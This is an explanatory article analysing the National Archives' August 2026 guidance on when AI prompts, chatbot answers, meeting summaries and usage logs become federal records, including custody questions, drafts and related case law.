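# When Government Use of AI Creates a Federal Record: The National Archives' Guidance of August 2026

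## What did the National Archives tell agencies about AI and records?

On 21 August 2026 the National Archives and Records Administration (the National Archives, or NARA), which sets recordkeeping rules for US federal agencies, sent those agencies a seven-page memo about artificial intelligence. Officials across the government now use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and an exchange can leave behind what the official typed, what the system returned, and sometimes a log of both. The memo covers which of this text counts as a federal record, which an agency may destroy only under an approved rule. Broadly, the National Archives says that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, but that an agency may create one by what it then does with the material.

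### Federal recordkeeping in brief

Congress passed the Federal Records Act in 1950, and training slides from the American Society of Access Professionals (2022) list updates in 2014 and 2020. The Act requires the head of each agency to make and preserve records that adequately document its organization, functions, policies, decisions, procedures and essential transactions, according to the National Archives' *Records Management by Federal Agencies (44 U.S.C. Chapter 31)*. Those records should also contain the information needed to protect the legal and financial rights of the government and of people directly affected by the agency's activities. Agency heads must run a continuing records program and guard against the loss of records. They must also tell the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, if someone unlawfully removes or destroys records or threatens to do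 so.

Under GovInfo's *Public Printing and Documents*, the part of the US Code that deals with records, the Archivist gives agencies guidance and assistance, issues standards and guidelines, and may inspect agencies' records and how they manage them.

A federal record is recorded information, in any format, that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and preserves, or should preserve, as evidence of its activities or for the value of the information. Everything else is non-record material, which agencies can discard without approval. They can discard federal records only under a records schedule, which sets how long they must keep a type of record and what happens to it afterwards. Each agency drafts schedules for the records unique to it, and the National Archives writes General Records Schedules for the types that most agencies hold.

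The Archivist must approve every schedule, and the National Archives invites public comment on any that would permit destruction. If no schedule covers a record, the agency must treat it as permanent until one does. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Records Scheduling & Appraisal* (2020) puts the share of records that turn out to be permanent at around 3 percent. If a chatbot's answer is a federal record, an official cannot delete it until a schedule allows, but it does not necessarily have to be kept forever, and some records can be deleted quickly.

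The Federal Records Act governs what agencies must document and keep, while the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask to see "agency records". The courts have defined that category, which only partly overlaps with federal records.

### The memo

The document, AC 11.2026, is part of the "AC" series of memos to agency records officers. William Fischer, the acting Chief Records Officer for the US Government, signed a one-page cover note to those officers. The attached memo, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, is also addressed to heads of agencies and departments, their legal counsel, and the senior officials responsible for records management. This wider audience fits the memo's recommendation that agencies work with their lawyers and information technology staff to adopt formal AI policies.

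The guidance has two parts. In Part I, the National Archives explains how to apply the definition of a federal record to "AI materials", its term for inputs, outputs, data, audit trails (logs of queries and results), software and whatever else goes into using AI. Part II is about destruction. Agencies may dispose of AI-related federal records only under an approved schedule, and the National Archives identifies existing schedules that fit many of them. An appendix covers the paperwork of buying, testing and running AI systems.

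The National Archives had five common uses of AI in view:

- a user types prompts or queries to research a topic;
- a user asks for a summary or synthesis of several documents;
- a user has the platform prepare a first draft;
- a user has it produce a transcript or summary of a meeting;
- a user has it review and revise a document.

In all five, a person asks for text and gets text back. The list doesn't include systems that score benefit applications, or software agents that carry out a task across several programs while the user does something else. The National Archives said agencies' use of AI would probably "expand and evolve", and it reserved the right to issue more guidance as new uses appear. New uses may appear soon. Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that Google announced a preview of an "agentic" Gemini product for government services in October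 2026.

The National Archives' central point, on the first page of its guidance, is that using an AI platform "does not, in and of itself, result in the creation of federal records". But later use of AI-generated material in agency business "may result in the creation of federal records", depending on circumstances such as whether the agency relies on the material to make a decision, circulates it, or puts it into an agency system.

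Read together, the two sentences make a narrower claim than the first does alone. The phrase "in and of itself" means only that opening a chatbot and typing into it is not enough to create a federal record. It does not exempt anything that happens afterwards. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* gave the central point correctly but blurred this distinction by reporting that "uses of" commercial programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT probably do not count as federal records. The National Archives listed the commercial software itself as a likely non-record. ChatGPT as a product is no more a record of the agency's work than its copy of a word processor is. A ChatGPT answer that an official saves in an agency system and uses for official business is on the list of things that probably are federal records.

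*Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (Fischer, 2026), the cover note, repeats the memo's statement that the guidance covers only records management under the Federal Records Act. The guidance sets no policy on AI governance, e-discovery (the search for electronic evidence in a lawsuit), privacy, security or ethical use. An agency may therefore correctly conclude that a chat log is not a federal record and still face a court's demand for it. That conclusion also does not settle whether the employee should have typed the information into the chatbot.

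### What force it has

A memo of this kind ranks below the statute and the regulations that the National Archives issues under it. On its page *Memos to Agency Records Officers (AC Memos)*, the National Archives describes the series as "general announcements issued via email" and cautions that the memos posted there do not necessarily represent current guidance. That description predates the AI memo. Since 2024 the series has included both notices of canceled meetings and recordkeeping requirements for third-party messaging apps, so an agency can tell little from the label "AC memo" about how seriously to take any one of them. The National Archives has given the AI memo some prominence, listing it first among the "Important Topics" on its *Office of the Chief Records Officer for the U.S. Government* page by early September 2026.

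The Archivist can make binding determinations about what counts as a record. Under the section of the Act that defines a record, in the text published by GovInfo, the Archivist's determination of whether recorded information is a record "shall be binding on all Federal agencies". The memo does not appear to be such a determination. It quotes the definition but never cites the binding power, sorts its examples into what would "likely" be a record and what likely would not, and leaves each agency with "principal responsibility" for deciding, with case-by-case help from the National Archives. On that reading, Part I is advice about how to apply the law. An agency does not break a rule merely by sorting its AI materials differently from the memo, and it still has to satisfy the Act even if it follows the memo closely.

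Part II has a stronger legal basis, because the statute itself bans destroying records without an approved schedule. Agencies were already telling their staff this. For example, the Department of Education's *Federal Records Act* page describes schedules as mandatory.

The National Archives appears to have issued no further guidance on AI and records by early December 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reported in October that the federal government has started calling AI "super intelligence", so anyone looking for later guidance may need to search for that term.

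### Why the question came up in 2026

The National Archives gave no reason for the memo's timing except that agencies' use of AI is relatively new and likely to grow. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, an article in the trade publication FedScoop, linked the memo to a rise in AI use across government. It attributed that rise partly to the "OneGov" deals of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, and put the number of users at over 3.4 million in May 2026.

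That figure comes from Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products. She said in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* that more than 120 orders had provided "this new technology, or availability" to about 3.4 million people across government. She was describing how many people could open the tools, which may be far more than the number who do. A September GSA release similarly credited the AI agreements with expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

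The companies' own numbers don't show how much text the memo applies to. OpenAI counts over a million government users of ChatGPT, but that includes state and local governments. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) reports that use of Claude in federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year, and that weekly users of its government version rose about eightfold between February and October. Neither figure comes with a starting number, so the totals could still be small. The growth does help explain why records officers would want guidance.

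Low prices had much to do with the spread of AI in agencies. GSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Within about two weeks, GSA added Claude for $1, open to all three branches of government, and agreed to a price of $0.47 per agency for Google's Gemini. When the National Archives sent its memo a year later, all three offers were due to end on 30 September 2026, and what would replace them was not yet public.

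All three tools remained available. A 27-month agreement replaced OpenAI's offer, with a 50 percent discount on usage, no minimum order and an end date of 31 December 2028 (FedScoop, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic first extended its $1 offer by a month, to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Four days before that date, GSA announced that a 40 percent discount on usage would replace it, but named no end date. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the new deal had no minimum purchase. Google kept its old price and extended its deadline twice, first to 15 November (FedScoop, *Google extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*) and then to 28 February 2027.

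So the memo applies to a practice that continued after the introductory offers ended, though agencies now pay for ChatGPT and Claude according to how much they use. Smeltzer had warned in August that prices would "eventually increase". It is too early to tell whether officials will ask fewer questions now that each one adds to the bill.

### The National Archives' earlier positions on AI

The National Archives was studying AI and records some years before most officials had a chatbot to use. In October 2020 Laurence Brewer, then Chief Records Officer, announced a white paper on "cognitive technologies", which included the internet of things, robotic process automation (software that performs repetitive office tasks), machine learning and AI. Brewer (2020), in *New Cognitive Technologies White Paper*, presented it as research. The white paper described the technologies, discussed bias and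 ethics, and analyzed how the technologies might affect the creation, appraisal, scheduling and transfer of records. The 2026 memo is narrower and expressly excludes ethics. It is also more practical, because officials can compare a particular prompt or meeting summary with its examples.

In May 2024, the National Archives barred its staff from using ChatGPT for work and blocked the site on its computers, citing an "unacceptable risk" to agency data, Federal News Network reported. Keith Day, its chief information security officer, told employees that anything they entered into the commercial service could become training material that the agency could not remove. He was more open to Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, which he said kept federal data in a private repository. Other agencies had similar worries. GSA, which now buys AI tools in bulk, had blocked public chatbots on its computers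 in June 2023.

Day objected to staff using ChatGPT in 2024 for security reasons, because the company held their conversations. The ban did not depend on whether a prompt was a federal record, but the company's possession of the text does bear on that question in the 2026 memo. Under the memo, an agency has not necessarily "received" text that is only on a company's platform, which counts against the text being a federal record.

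By then the National Archives was using AI itself. Shakir (2025), in *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, reported that employees and contractors had internal guidance for one approved generative AI assistant, but did not name it. They could use it only for agency business, could not enter classified or sensitive data, and had to have a person check every output. The National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* now lists Google Gemini as "deployed in production" across the agency's email, documents, spreadsheets and video meetings, where it helps staff summarize and draft. The agency is also using OpenAI's models again, through Microsoft's cloud service, to tag about two million digital records for museum visitors.

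The memo's five uses also include summarizing, drafting and meetings, so the National Archives has to decide when its own staff's use of AI creates a federal record. The memo requires agencies to build records management into their AI policies. Shakir's summary of the internal guidance, written eleven months earlier, lists safeguards for data, accuracy and incident reporting, but no rule about keeping prompts or answers.

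## When does a prompt or an AI answer become a federal record?

A prompt or an AI answer must meet two conditions to be a federal record. Under the U.S. Code's *Definition of records*, which Congress last rewrote in 2014, an agency must have "made or received" the recorded information under federal law or in connection with public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation," because of its value as evidence or information.

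A federal record can be in any format. Recorded information includes anything "created, manipulated, communicated, or stored in digital or electronic form", so a chatbot exchange counts just as a letter does. Before 2014 the definition began with books, papers, maps and photographs. Congress excluded only library and museum material kept for reference or exhibition, and duplicate copies that an agency keeps only for convenience.

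Almost any work prompt meets the first condition. An official who asks Gemini about a regulation has made something in connection with public business, even if the answer is useless. The National Archives therefore emphasizes the second condition, saying that information does not become a record "merely because it is made or received by a federal agency".

### How the National Archives reads the four terms

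Information counts as "made" when an agency, its employees or its contractors create or record it in the course of their official duties. The National Archives adds that employees often make records when they create something and share it, but gives no AI example. A prompt written by an employee easily fits this definition. An AI answer is less obvious because a company's model composed the words. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009), the method of creating information doesn't matter. The National Archives' *Records Basics*, a standing web page for records staff, also counts information that agency "employees or systems" create and record. An agency could reasonably treat a chatbot's answer as something its employee made with a tool.

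Under the regulation, an agency **receives** information when its staff, or someone acting for them, accept or collect it in the course of official duties, regardless of who produced it or how it arrived. An answer that an official copies from ChatGPT into an agency file clearly fits this definition, though the National Archives treats text differently if it stays on the AI company's platform.

**Preserved** means filed, stored or otherwise kept in a systematic way. The National Archives takes its AI example from Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) work. An agency may decide that its FOIA staff must save, in each case file, the prompts they used to have AI search for documents. If the agency later has to describe its search in a declaration (a formal written statement for a court), the prompts are its evidence. The prompt matters more than the output here because its wording might show whether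 the search was fair, which a list of the documents found doesn't.

Material is **appropriate for preservation** if the agency should keep it, a decision the Code of Federal Regulations leaves to "the judgment of the agency". An AI exchange may be a record even if no existing retention policy covers it, and an agency that determines it needs the exchange for legal or business reasons should treat it as one.

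The FOIA example also shows the difference between "preserved" and "appropriate for preservation." If an employee runs the search and forgets to save the prompts, nobody has preserved them. But they are appropriate for preservation from the moment she types them, because the agency has already decided that prompts like these belong in the file.

The National Archives repeats a list from the regulations to guide an agency's judgment. An agency's records must document how it formed and carried out its basic policies and decisions, help officials' successors act, make proper scrutiny by Congress possible, and protect the rights of people the government affects. For any prompt, an agency can ask whether someone who later had to take over the work, or check it, would need to see what the official typed.

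### Six circumstances to weigh

The National Archives condenses the definition into six circumstances. An agency should consider whether:

- it used the material in the course of official business;
- it relied on the material in making a decision;
- someone circulated the material or shared it with others;
- the agency integrated the material into its systems;
- the agency had control of the material;
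- the agency must otherwise keep the material to meet its business or legal obligations.

The words "such as" introduce the list, so an agency can consider other circumstances too. The National Archives doesn't rank the six or say how many an agency needs to find.

Some readers have turned the memo into a checklist. FedScoop reported that agencies should keep AI material if they rely on it in decisions, use it for official business, circulate it or put it into an agency system. *NARA's AI Records Guidance (AC 11.2026)* (2026), by the software vendor Qflow, presents the same four criteria as questions in a diagram and adds a rule that any single yes makes the material a record. That rule is not in the memo. The four questions match the examples on the memo's first page, but the fuller list on its second and third pages has six entries.

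Qflow's rule also conflicts with the National Archives' guidance on particular materials. The National Archives lists a prompt as a likely record only if the agency has saved it in a system and someone has also circulated it or used it for official purposes, whereas saving it would be enough under Qflow's rule.

The National Archives' *Bulletin 2014-02* (2013), on social media, lists four questions, including whether the information exists only on the social media site and whether the agency has a business need for it. If the answer to any of them is yes, the content "is likely to be a Federal record". The AI memo has no equivalent sentence.

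The sixth circumstance nearly settles the question by itself, because text that an agency made or received and is legally required to keep is almost by definition appropriate for preservation. The other five are evidence about whether the agency ought to keep the text. A records officer with a hard case might do well to consider the sixth circumstance first.

The first circumstance depends on whether the agency went on to use the *text* of the prompt or answer for official business. An official who asks a chatbot a work question is plainly on official business, but that isn't enough. If it were, nearly every prompt would satisfy the first circumstance, and the National Archives could hardly say that use of an AI platform does not in itself create records.

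None of this is specific to AI. The National Archives had already given agencies eight considerations, drawn from court decisions in FOIA cases, for distinguishing an employee's personal papers from the agency's records. Several reappear in the AI memo, including distribution, use and control. On that older page, the National Archives warns that neither a document's location in an agency nor its use is conclusive, but says that a document an employee distributed to other employees for an official purpose "is an agency record". "Agency record" is the FOIA term, so this rule doesn't automatically apply to federal records, but it suggests that distribution deserves more weight than its place in the memo's list of six factors implies.

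### Prompts, answers and meeting summaries

The memo also sorts common AI materials into likely records and likely non-records. The entries below cover officials' prompts and the answers they receive.

| Material | Likely a federal record if | Likely not a federal record if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and queries | The agency has captured and saved them in its own system, and someone has circulated them to other employees or used them for official purposes beyond personal convenience | (No separate entry) |
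| Answers and other outputs | The agency has captured and saved them in its own system and uses them for official business | The agency does not act on them, as with research results it never uses |
| Meeting summaries and notes | Someone circulates them to other employees, or they serve as the official record of the meeting | The user made them as a memory aid, and nobody circulates them or uses them as the official record |

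Meeting summaries are the easiest to classify because circulating one is enough to make it a likely record, regardless of where it is saved. If a meeting tool automatically emails its summary to every employee who attended, the summary has circulated, even if nobody reads it.

Transcripts are harder to classify, because the National Archives includes them among the five common uses of AI but leaves them out of both lists. In earlier advice, the National Archives (2023) told agencies that employees create federal records when they conduct agency business on collaboration platforms such as Microsoft Teams and Zoom, and gave meeting recordings as a common example. A full transcript is more like a recording than one person's notes, so an agency would have trouble defending a rule that transcripts are never records. The earlier advice is also much broader than the AI memo's starting point, probably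 in part because messages on Teams pass between people, whereas a chatbot exchange may involve only one official.

It is unclear who owns the private notes in the last row of the table. The National Archives treats work notes kept only for personal convenience as personal files, and personal files as a kind of non-record. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Records; General* (2009), the government owns non-record materials, while personal files belong to an individual. Ownership matters when employees leave, because they need the agency's approval to take non-record materials with them. It would be odd if an AI summary of a confidential staff meeting belonged to whichever attendee asked for it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a file labeled "personal" is still a federal record if someone uses it to transact public business.

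The entries for answers leave a gap. If an official reads an answer on the screen, acts on it and closes the window, the answer fits neither list. It is not among the likely records because nobody saved it in an agency system, and it is not among the likely non-records because the official acted on it. Agencies most need guidance when AI has affected their work but left nothing in their files.

The AI memo also conflicts somewhat with the National Archives' general advice on computer systems. The *Records Basics* page describes the outputs of an agency information system, "even query results", as records that need a schedule unless they are transitory (needed only briefly). Under the AI memo, query results that nobody acts on are probably not records. The two positions are compatible if the older advice concerns systems that hold an agency's own data and the memo concerns general-purpose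 chatbots. But many agencies will want to connect the two, for example by letting an AI assistant search a case database, and the National Archives hasn't said which position then applies to a result that nobody uses.

The non-record list also includes commercial software, but only the application itself, not what officials type into it or what it returns.

### Does someone have to save a prompt first?

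The memo's entry for prompts treats a prompt as a record only if the agency has captured and saved it. But its explanation of "appropriate for preservation" says material can be a record even if the agency has no policy for keeping it. A revealing prompt that an official never saves therefore fails the first test but may meet the second.

The text of the statute favors the reading that unsaved material can be a record. It covers material that is "preserved *or* appropriate for preservation", and the words after "or" would add nothing if only saved material counted. The statute also requires that an agency made or received the information. A prompt meets that requirement because an agency employee made it.

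The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, dealt with the same phrase in *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993). Researchers and nonprofit groups had sued over email at the White House and the National Security Council, where staff were supposed to print out any message that was a record. The government argued that agency heads had sweeping discretion to decide which documents were appropriate for preservation. The court disagreed, so it saw no need to consider whether anyone had also "preserved" the messages.

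The court accepted that an agency has some discretion over a particular document. But it would not let the government declare seven years of substantive email inappropriate for preservation all at once, especially since the officials admitted they had never surveyed what the systems contained. Quoting an earlier decision, the judges noted that agencies "have a built-in incentive to dispose of records" relating to their mistakes. An agency that declared every unsaved prompt a non-record would be open to the same objection, because employees could then decide whether a prompt was a record by choosing whether to save it.

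*Armstrong* doesn't settle the matter for chatbots. In that case, the messages were on the government's own systems and passed between officials, and the government had conceded that the systems held information about the agencies' policies and decisions. The court also said that "[n]ot all scribbles and off-the-cuff comments" would qualify as records, and many prompts are comparable to scribbles. But the 2014 rewrite kept the phrase the court interpreted.

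Another part of the Act suggests that a record can exist before it reaches an agency system. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure requirement for official business conducted using non-official electronic messaging accounts*, an official who creates a record in a private messaging account must copy it to an official account at the time or forward it there within 20 days. The provision covers only systems for communicating "between individuals", so it probably doesn't apply to a conversation with a chatbot, but it requires officials to copy a message because the message is already a record.

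The National Archives took this view of social media in its 2013 bulletin, which advised agencies that they could leave short-lived records on an outside platform without capturing them. That advice makes sense only if uncaptured material can be a record. *NARA Bulletin 2011-02*, which the 2013 bulletin replaced, stated more directly that where and how an agency stores information "does not affect how agencies identify Federal records".

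The AI memo can sensibly be reconciled with all this, because the National Archives offers its list as examples of what "would likely be" records, not as a complete list. A prompt that an agency has saved and used is a clear case, but an unsaved prompt is less clear because the agency has to decide whether it *should* have saved it. An agency will almost never need to save a request to fix the grammar in an email.

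The capture rule is practical because employees can easily tell whether they saved something, while they may struggle to judge whether a future investigator would want it. But an agency that relied on capture alone would define records more narrowly than Congress did.

### Drafts and doubtful cases

Two of the five common uses in the memo, preparing a first draft and revising a document, produce drafts. Agencies already have a rule for these. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, preliminary drafts, rough notes and similar working files are records that an agency must keep if they meet both of two conditions:

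- the creator circulated them, or made them available, to other employees for an official purpose such as approval or comment;
- they contain unique information, such as substantive comments, that adds to a proper understanding of how the agency formed or carried out its policies and decisions.

An AI-written first draft fails the first condition if one official rewrites it and nobody else sees it. Asking the chatbot to review the draft doesn't change that, because the regulation concerns circulation to other *employees*. Once colleagues add substantive comments to a shared version, the draft probably meets both conditions.

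The National Archives isn't consistent about drafts that meet only one condition. On its *Records Basics* page, it first repeats the regulation and then advises that working drafts are non-records "only if" nobody circulated them and they contain no unique content. Under that advice, unique content alone rules out non-record status. In the AI memo, the National Archives omits the unique-content condition and lists "uncirculated rough notes and preliminary drafts" among the working files that can be non-records.

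This affects prompts more than answers. A chatbot's first draft of a letter may contain little that is particular to the agency, while the prompt may contain a lot, for example if an official told the system to justify a decision the office had already made. Nobody else has seen the prompt, so the regulation on working files doesn't require the agency to keep it. But because the prompt is unique and explains the letter better than its text does, the agency couldn't dismiss it as a non-record under the "only if" formula.

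The AI memo tells agencies to follow section 1222.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations when they manage non-records, but it doesn't repeat the section's most useful rule, which is that an agency that cannot clearly determine whether material is a record should treat it as one. Many cases fall between the memo's lists of what is "likely" and "likely not" a record, and in those cases the regulation favors keeping the material. That includes the answer that the official acted on before closing the window, if the text still exists somewhere.

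The same section requires agencies to keep electronic non-records readily identifiable and separable from records. This is awkward with chat histories, because an official may use one long conversation to shorten an email, look up an acronym and then compare two enforcement strategies. Unless the agency can separate the strategy comparison from the rest, it may have to treat the whole conversation as a record. The agency may be able to destroy many such records quickly under existing schedules, which would reduce the burden.

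### One answer, several uses

The National Archives gives an example of an AI exchange that is likely a non-record. An employee who is exploring topics for a white paper asks an AI platform a question. She has turned on query logging in case she wants to look back at her queries. Then the focus of her assignment changes, and she never saves the exchange in an agency system, shows it to a coworker or uses it in her research.

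That conclusion seems right, but the case is easy because every fact given supports it. The case gets harder if she uses the answer.

If she pastes the answer into her draft of the white paper and saves it on the agency's network, the answer matches the entry for outputs, because it is in an agency system and she is using it for official business. But it is also part of a preliminary draft that nobody else has seen, which the National Archives lists among possible non-records. The memo doesn't settle which description takes precedence. The regulation on working files is more specific and has more legal force, so the draft can probably remain a non-record for now. This matters little if she finishes the paper, because the final version will be a record and will contain whatever she kept of the answer.

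Next, she emails the answer to a colleague and asks whether it looks right. She has now circulated it for comment, one of the official purposes the regulation names, and the agency's email system holds a copy. The email is very likely a record, even more clearly if the colleague replies with substantive corrections. The original in her chat history doesn't automatically become one, because under the Code of Federal Regulations the status of each copy depends on how the agency uses it. If she pasted only the answer, her question exists only in the chat history.

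Finally, her director has to decide whether to move a benefits form entirely online or keep the paper version too. The director reads the answer, which favors going online, and chooses that policy because of it. The agency has now relied on the answer to make a decision, and it must document how it reaches decisions of this kind, so the answer should be in the file.

The question should probably be preserved too. If the employee had asked for "the best case for going online only", a later reader with just the answer would mistake a one-sided argument for a balanced comparison. That makes the prompt appropriate for preservation, although she never saved it and it doesn't match the memo's entry for prompts. If the exchange is a record, a decision memo that summarizes it can't replace it. In *Armstrong*, the D.C. Circuit found nothing in the Act that lets an agency keep a summary as the only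 record and discard the original at will.

An agency could fairly reply that it doesn't file every newspaper article a director reads before making a decision. The National Archives allows for this. Reference materials may not be records even if they "influence the employee's work"; they become records when an employee relies on them to conduct agency business, or when others use them for agency purposes. If the director had already settled on the online form and merely found the chatbot's answer reassuring, the agency could argue that the answer was background reading. Only the director may know whether it was, and a chatbot's answer is harder to classify than a newspaper article because it addresses the question the agency has to decide.

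## Who has to keep the chat histories and usage logs?

An agency can preserve a chatbot exchange only if it can get the text, and often an AI company has the only complete copy. How the official accessed the chatbot determines whether the agency can retrieve that copy and who might delete it first.

### Where a conversation is

Suppose an official uses a consumer chatbot through her personal account. The company stores each prompt and answer on its servers under her account, where she can reread or delete them. Her agency needs her help to do either, because it has no contract covering the account and may not know that the conversation took place.

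If the agency buys an enterprise account, the text is still stored outside the agency, on servers that the AI company runs or rents. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported in August 2025 that AI companies were reaching agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while waiting for federal security accreditation. But the agency is now the customer, so its administrators can usually control some settings and retrieve some conversations, though the extent depends on the product and the contract. Two agencies that use the same chatbot may therefore have different histories to search, and a records officer has to check her own agency's subscription terms.

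An agency can also run the chat system itself. In March 2025, GSA gave its staff a chatbot called GSAi, which connects them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because GSA operates the software between its employees and the models, it can keep its own log, regardless of what the companies keep. GSA was talking to other agencies about using GSAi, and Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said GSA would still maintain the platform's infrastructure and analytics if they did. GSA might then hold other agencies' chat histories, and the National Archives gives no example of such an arrangement.

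### Has an agency "received" text on a company's servers?

The National Archives addresses custody in its definition of "received". It says that AI-created information that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude "passively" retains is "not necessarily" received unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes.

This covers less than it may seem to. It applies to information "created by AI", which means the answers and not the prompts. The official wrote the prompts herself, and a federal record can be something an agency either made or received, so prompts can be records even if nobody "received" them. The words "not necessarily" also allow that an agency may have received an answer it never downloaded. And "passively" seems to describe a company that stores conversations routinely. An agency that sets its enterprise account to keep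 every conversation for three years has asked for that storage, and would have trouble calling it passive.

The Code of Federal Regulations gives the National Archives some support, since whether loaned or seized materials count as "received" depends on how they came into an agency's custody or how the agency used them. But the regulation's general definition of "received" depends on whether staff accepted or collected the material, and doesn't require a copy on an agency server. An official who asks Claude a question and reads the reply has arguably accepted it. The regulation also covers material that someone collects on an agency's behalf, which might include chats that a company stores under a government contract.

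### Logs that employees and agencies keep

An employee may turn on logging for herself, as the researcher in the white-paper example did. The National Archives says her log, or "audit trail", is likely a personal file if she keeps it only for her own convenience and nobody circulates it or uses it to make decisions.

That works well for a log an employee chose to keep. But some chatbots save every conversation unless the user turns the feature off, so a saved history is weak evidence that the employee wanted it as a memory aid. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires employees to clearly designate personal files and keep them separate from official records. Few people will label a chat history as personal, and one in an agency's enterprise account may well mix private reminders with work the agency needs.

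The National Archives describes an agency that instead keeps an audit trail of all employees' actions on their laptops and other work devices, including what they do in an AI system. It says that "mere retention" of the trail within the AI system does not establish that it is a federal record. The trail would become one if, for example, the agency captured it and used it in an investigation.

This position is harder to defend. A log of the whole staff isn't kept for any one person's convenience, so it can't be a personal file. If the agency stores it systematically, the agency has arguably "preserved" it under the memo's definition. The phrase "within the AI system" also matters, because software that monitors laptops normally sends its logs to the agency, not to the AI company. The agency has already captured such a log, and the only open question is whether the agency has used it.

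Some uses other than investigations also count. In its appendix, the National Archives matches certain AI user logs to existing records schedules once an agency has incorporated the logs into its systems and "used [them] in agency business". Routine security checks would seem to qualify, and so might billing, if someone compares a usage invoice with a log.

### When a log changes status

In one of the National Archives' examples, an agency keeps an audit trail of its employees' use of its AI platform, and its security department suspects one of them of using resources inappropriately. The department captures the trail of that employee's AI use over a particular period, stores it and uses it to investigate. The agency's file plan, which sets out what belongs in its files, requires reports of employees' internet activity to go into the case file if an investigation uses them, so the captured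 trail "has become a federal record".

The prompts became a record because the security department made a decision about them, possibly months after the employee typed them. The text itself did not change. The rest of the log, which covers his colleagues, presumably keeps its previous status.

A private draft can also change status, becoming a record when its author sends it to colleagues for comment. The author has a reason to keep the draft until then, but nobody knows in advance which part of a usage log an investigator will want.

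If someone deletes the log before the investigation begins, it can't become a record. On the National Archives' reading, the deletion doesn't violate the Federal Records Act, because the log was a non-record. The Code of Federal Regulations advises agencies to purge non-records that they no longer need for reference. An employee with a personal log could therefore clear it a week before her supervisor starts asking questions, though other laws might forbid this, for instance if she knew of a lawsuit.

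If a log was already a record, however, deleting it without an approved schedule would be unlawful, even if nobody had asked for it yet. For example, a log might contain the only account of how an official used a chatbot to compare two bidders for a contract. The agency probably should have kept that account from the start. Whoever deletes a log has to judge its value at the time, without knowing what will happen later.

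An agency can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping all its logs for a fixed period, long enough for most problems to be discovered. The National Archives doesn't recommend one for logs that are not records. If an AI company holds the log, the agency would also have to set that period in the contract or the account settings. Otherwise the company may delete logs before investigators can look at them.

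### The stricter rule for messages

Work messages on outside platforms raise the same custody problem, but the National Archives is much stricter about them. Its *NARA Bulletin 2023-02* (2023) says that electronic messages officials create or receive in the course of agency business are "likely federal records", and that messages can be on agency networks, on personal devices or with third-party hosts. Its *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* (2025) dropped "likely" and told agencies that such messages are federal records, even on a personal account in an app such as Signal or WhatsApp.

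So an official who texts a colleague to ask which of two bidders looks stronger has created a federal record. If she asks Claude the same question and saves nothing, she probably hasn't, judging by the examples in the AI memo. The distinction is reasonable for many prompts, which are closer to a web search or a note to oneself than to a message that reaches another person and may commit the agency to something. It is harder to justify for a long exchange in which an official works out what to do, because that exchange may explain her decision better than any text message.

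The 20-day rule for copying records out of private messaging accounts probably doesn't cover chatbots. An official who creates a federal record in a personal ChatGPT account must still preserve it, but she probably has no deadline under the rule for moving it. If she emails the exchange to a colleague from her private address, the rule applies to that email. An intentional violation is grounds for disciplinary action, according to the text published by GovInfo. An agency could use its own AI policy to set the same deadline for chatbots or ban work in personal accounts.

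The 2025 memo is stricter about deletion as well. The National Archives warned that an app's auto-delete function may violate the recordkeeping rules if users can't identify and preserve records before they disappear. Agencies may not assume that all messages are short-lived. Officials have to assess each record before deleting it, which the National Archives conceded can be "time-consuming and unfeasible". It therefore pointed agencies to software that captures messages automatically. The National Archives' *Electronic Messaging Compliance Assessment Toolkit* also points them to such software.

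The AI memo has no comparable warning or recommendation, though a chatbot that deletes conversations on a timer could also destroy records. The National Archives has not withdrawn its advice on messaging, and its *Annual Federal Records Management Reminders* (2026), sent in February, still referred agencies to it.

The lawsuit *American Oversight v. Hegseth* illustrates the timing problem. American Oversight, a watchdog group, believed that messages in a Signal chat among senior officials were federal records and would be deleted automatically. It sued all the agency heads in the chat, along with the National Archives, and asked the court to declare the messages records and order their preservation. It had to argue about the messages' status while they might already have been disappearing. An outsider would find this harder still with a chatbot, because a conversation with Claude, unlike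 a group chat, usually has only one person in it who could keep or reveal the messages.

### What federal contracts provide

A private company can hold federal records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials who administer contracts must safeguard records that a contractor creates, processes or possesses. If contractors carry out an agency's functions, the contract must specify that the government owns the necessary records and that the contractor will deliver them. Under the same regulation, "all data created for Government use" and delivered to the government, or falling under its legal control, "are Federal records".

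Read literally, this regulation could cover every answer that a chatbot gives an official under a government contract. The company's model creates the answer for the official's use. If the contract gives the government ownership of the answer, the government arguably has legal control of it even if nobody downloads it from the company's servers. The National Archives doesn't discuss this regulation in the AI memo.

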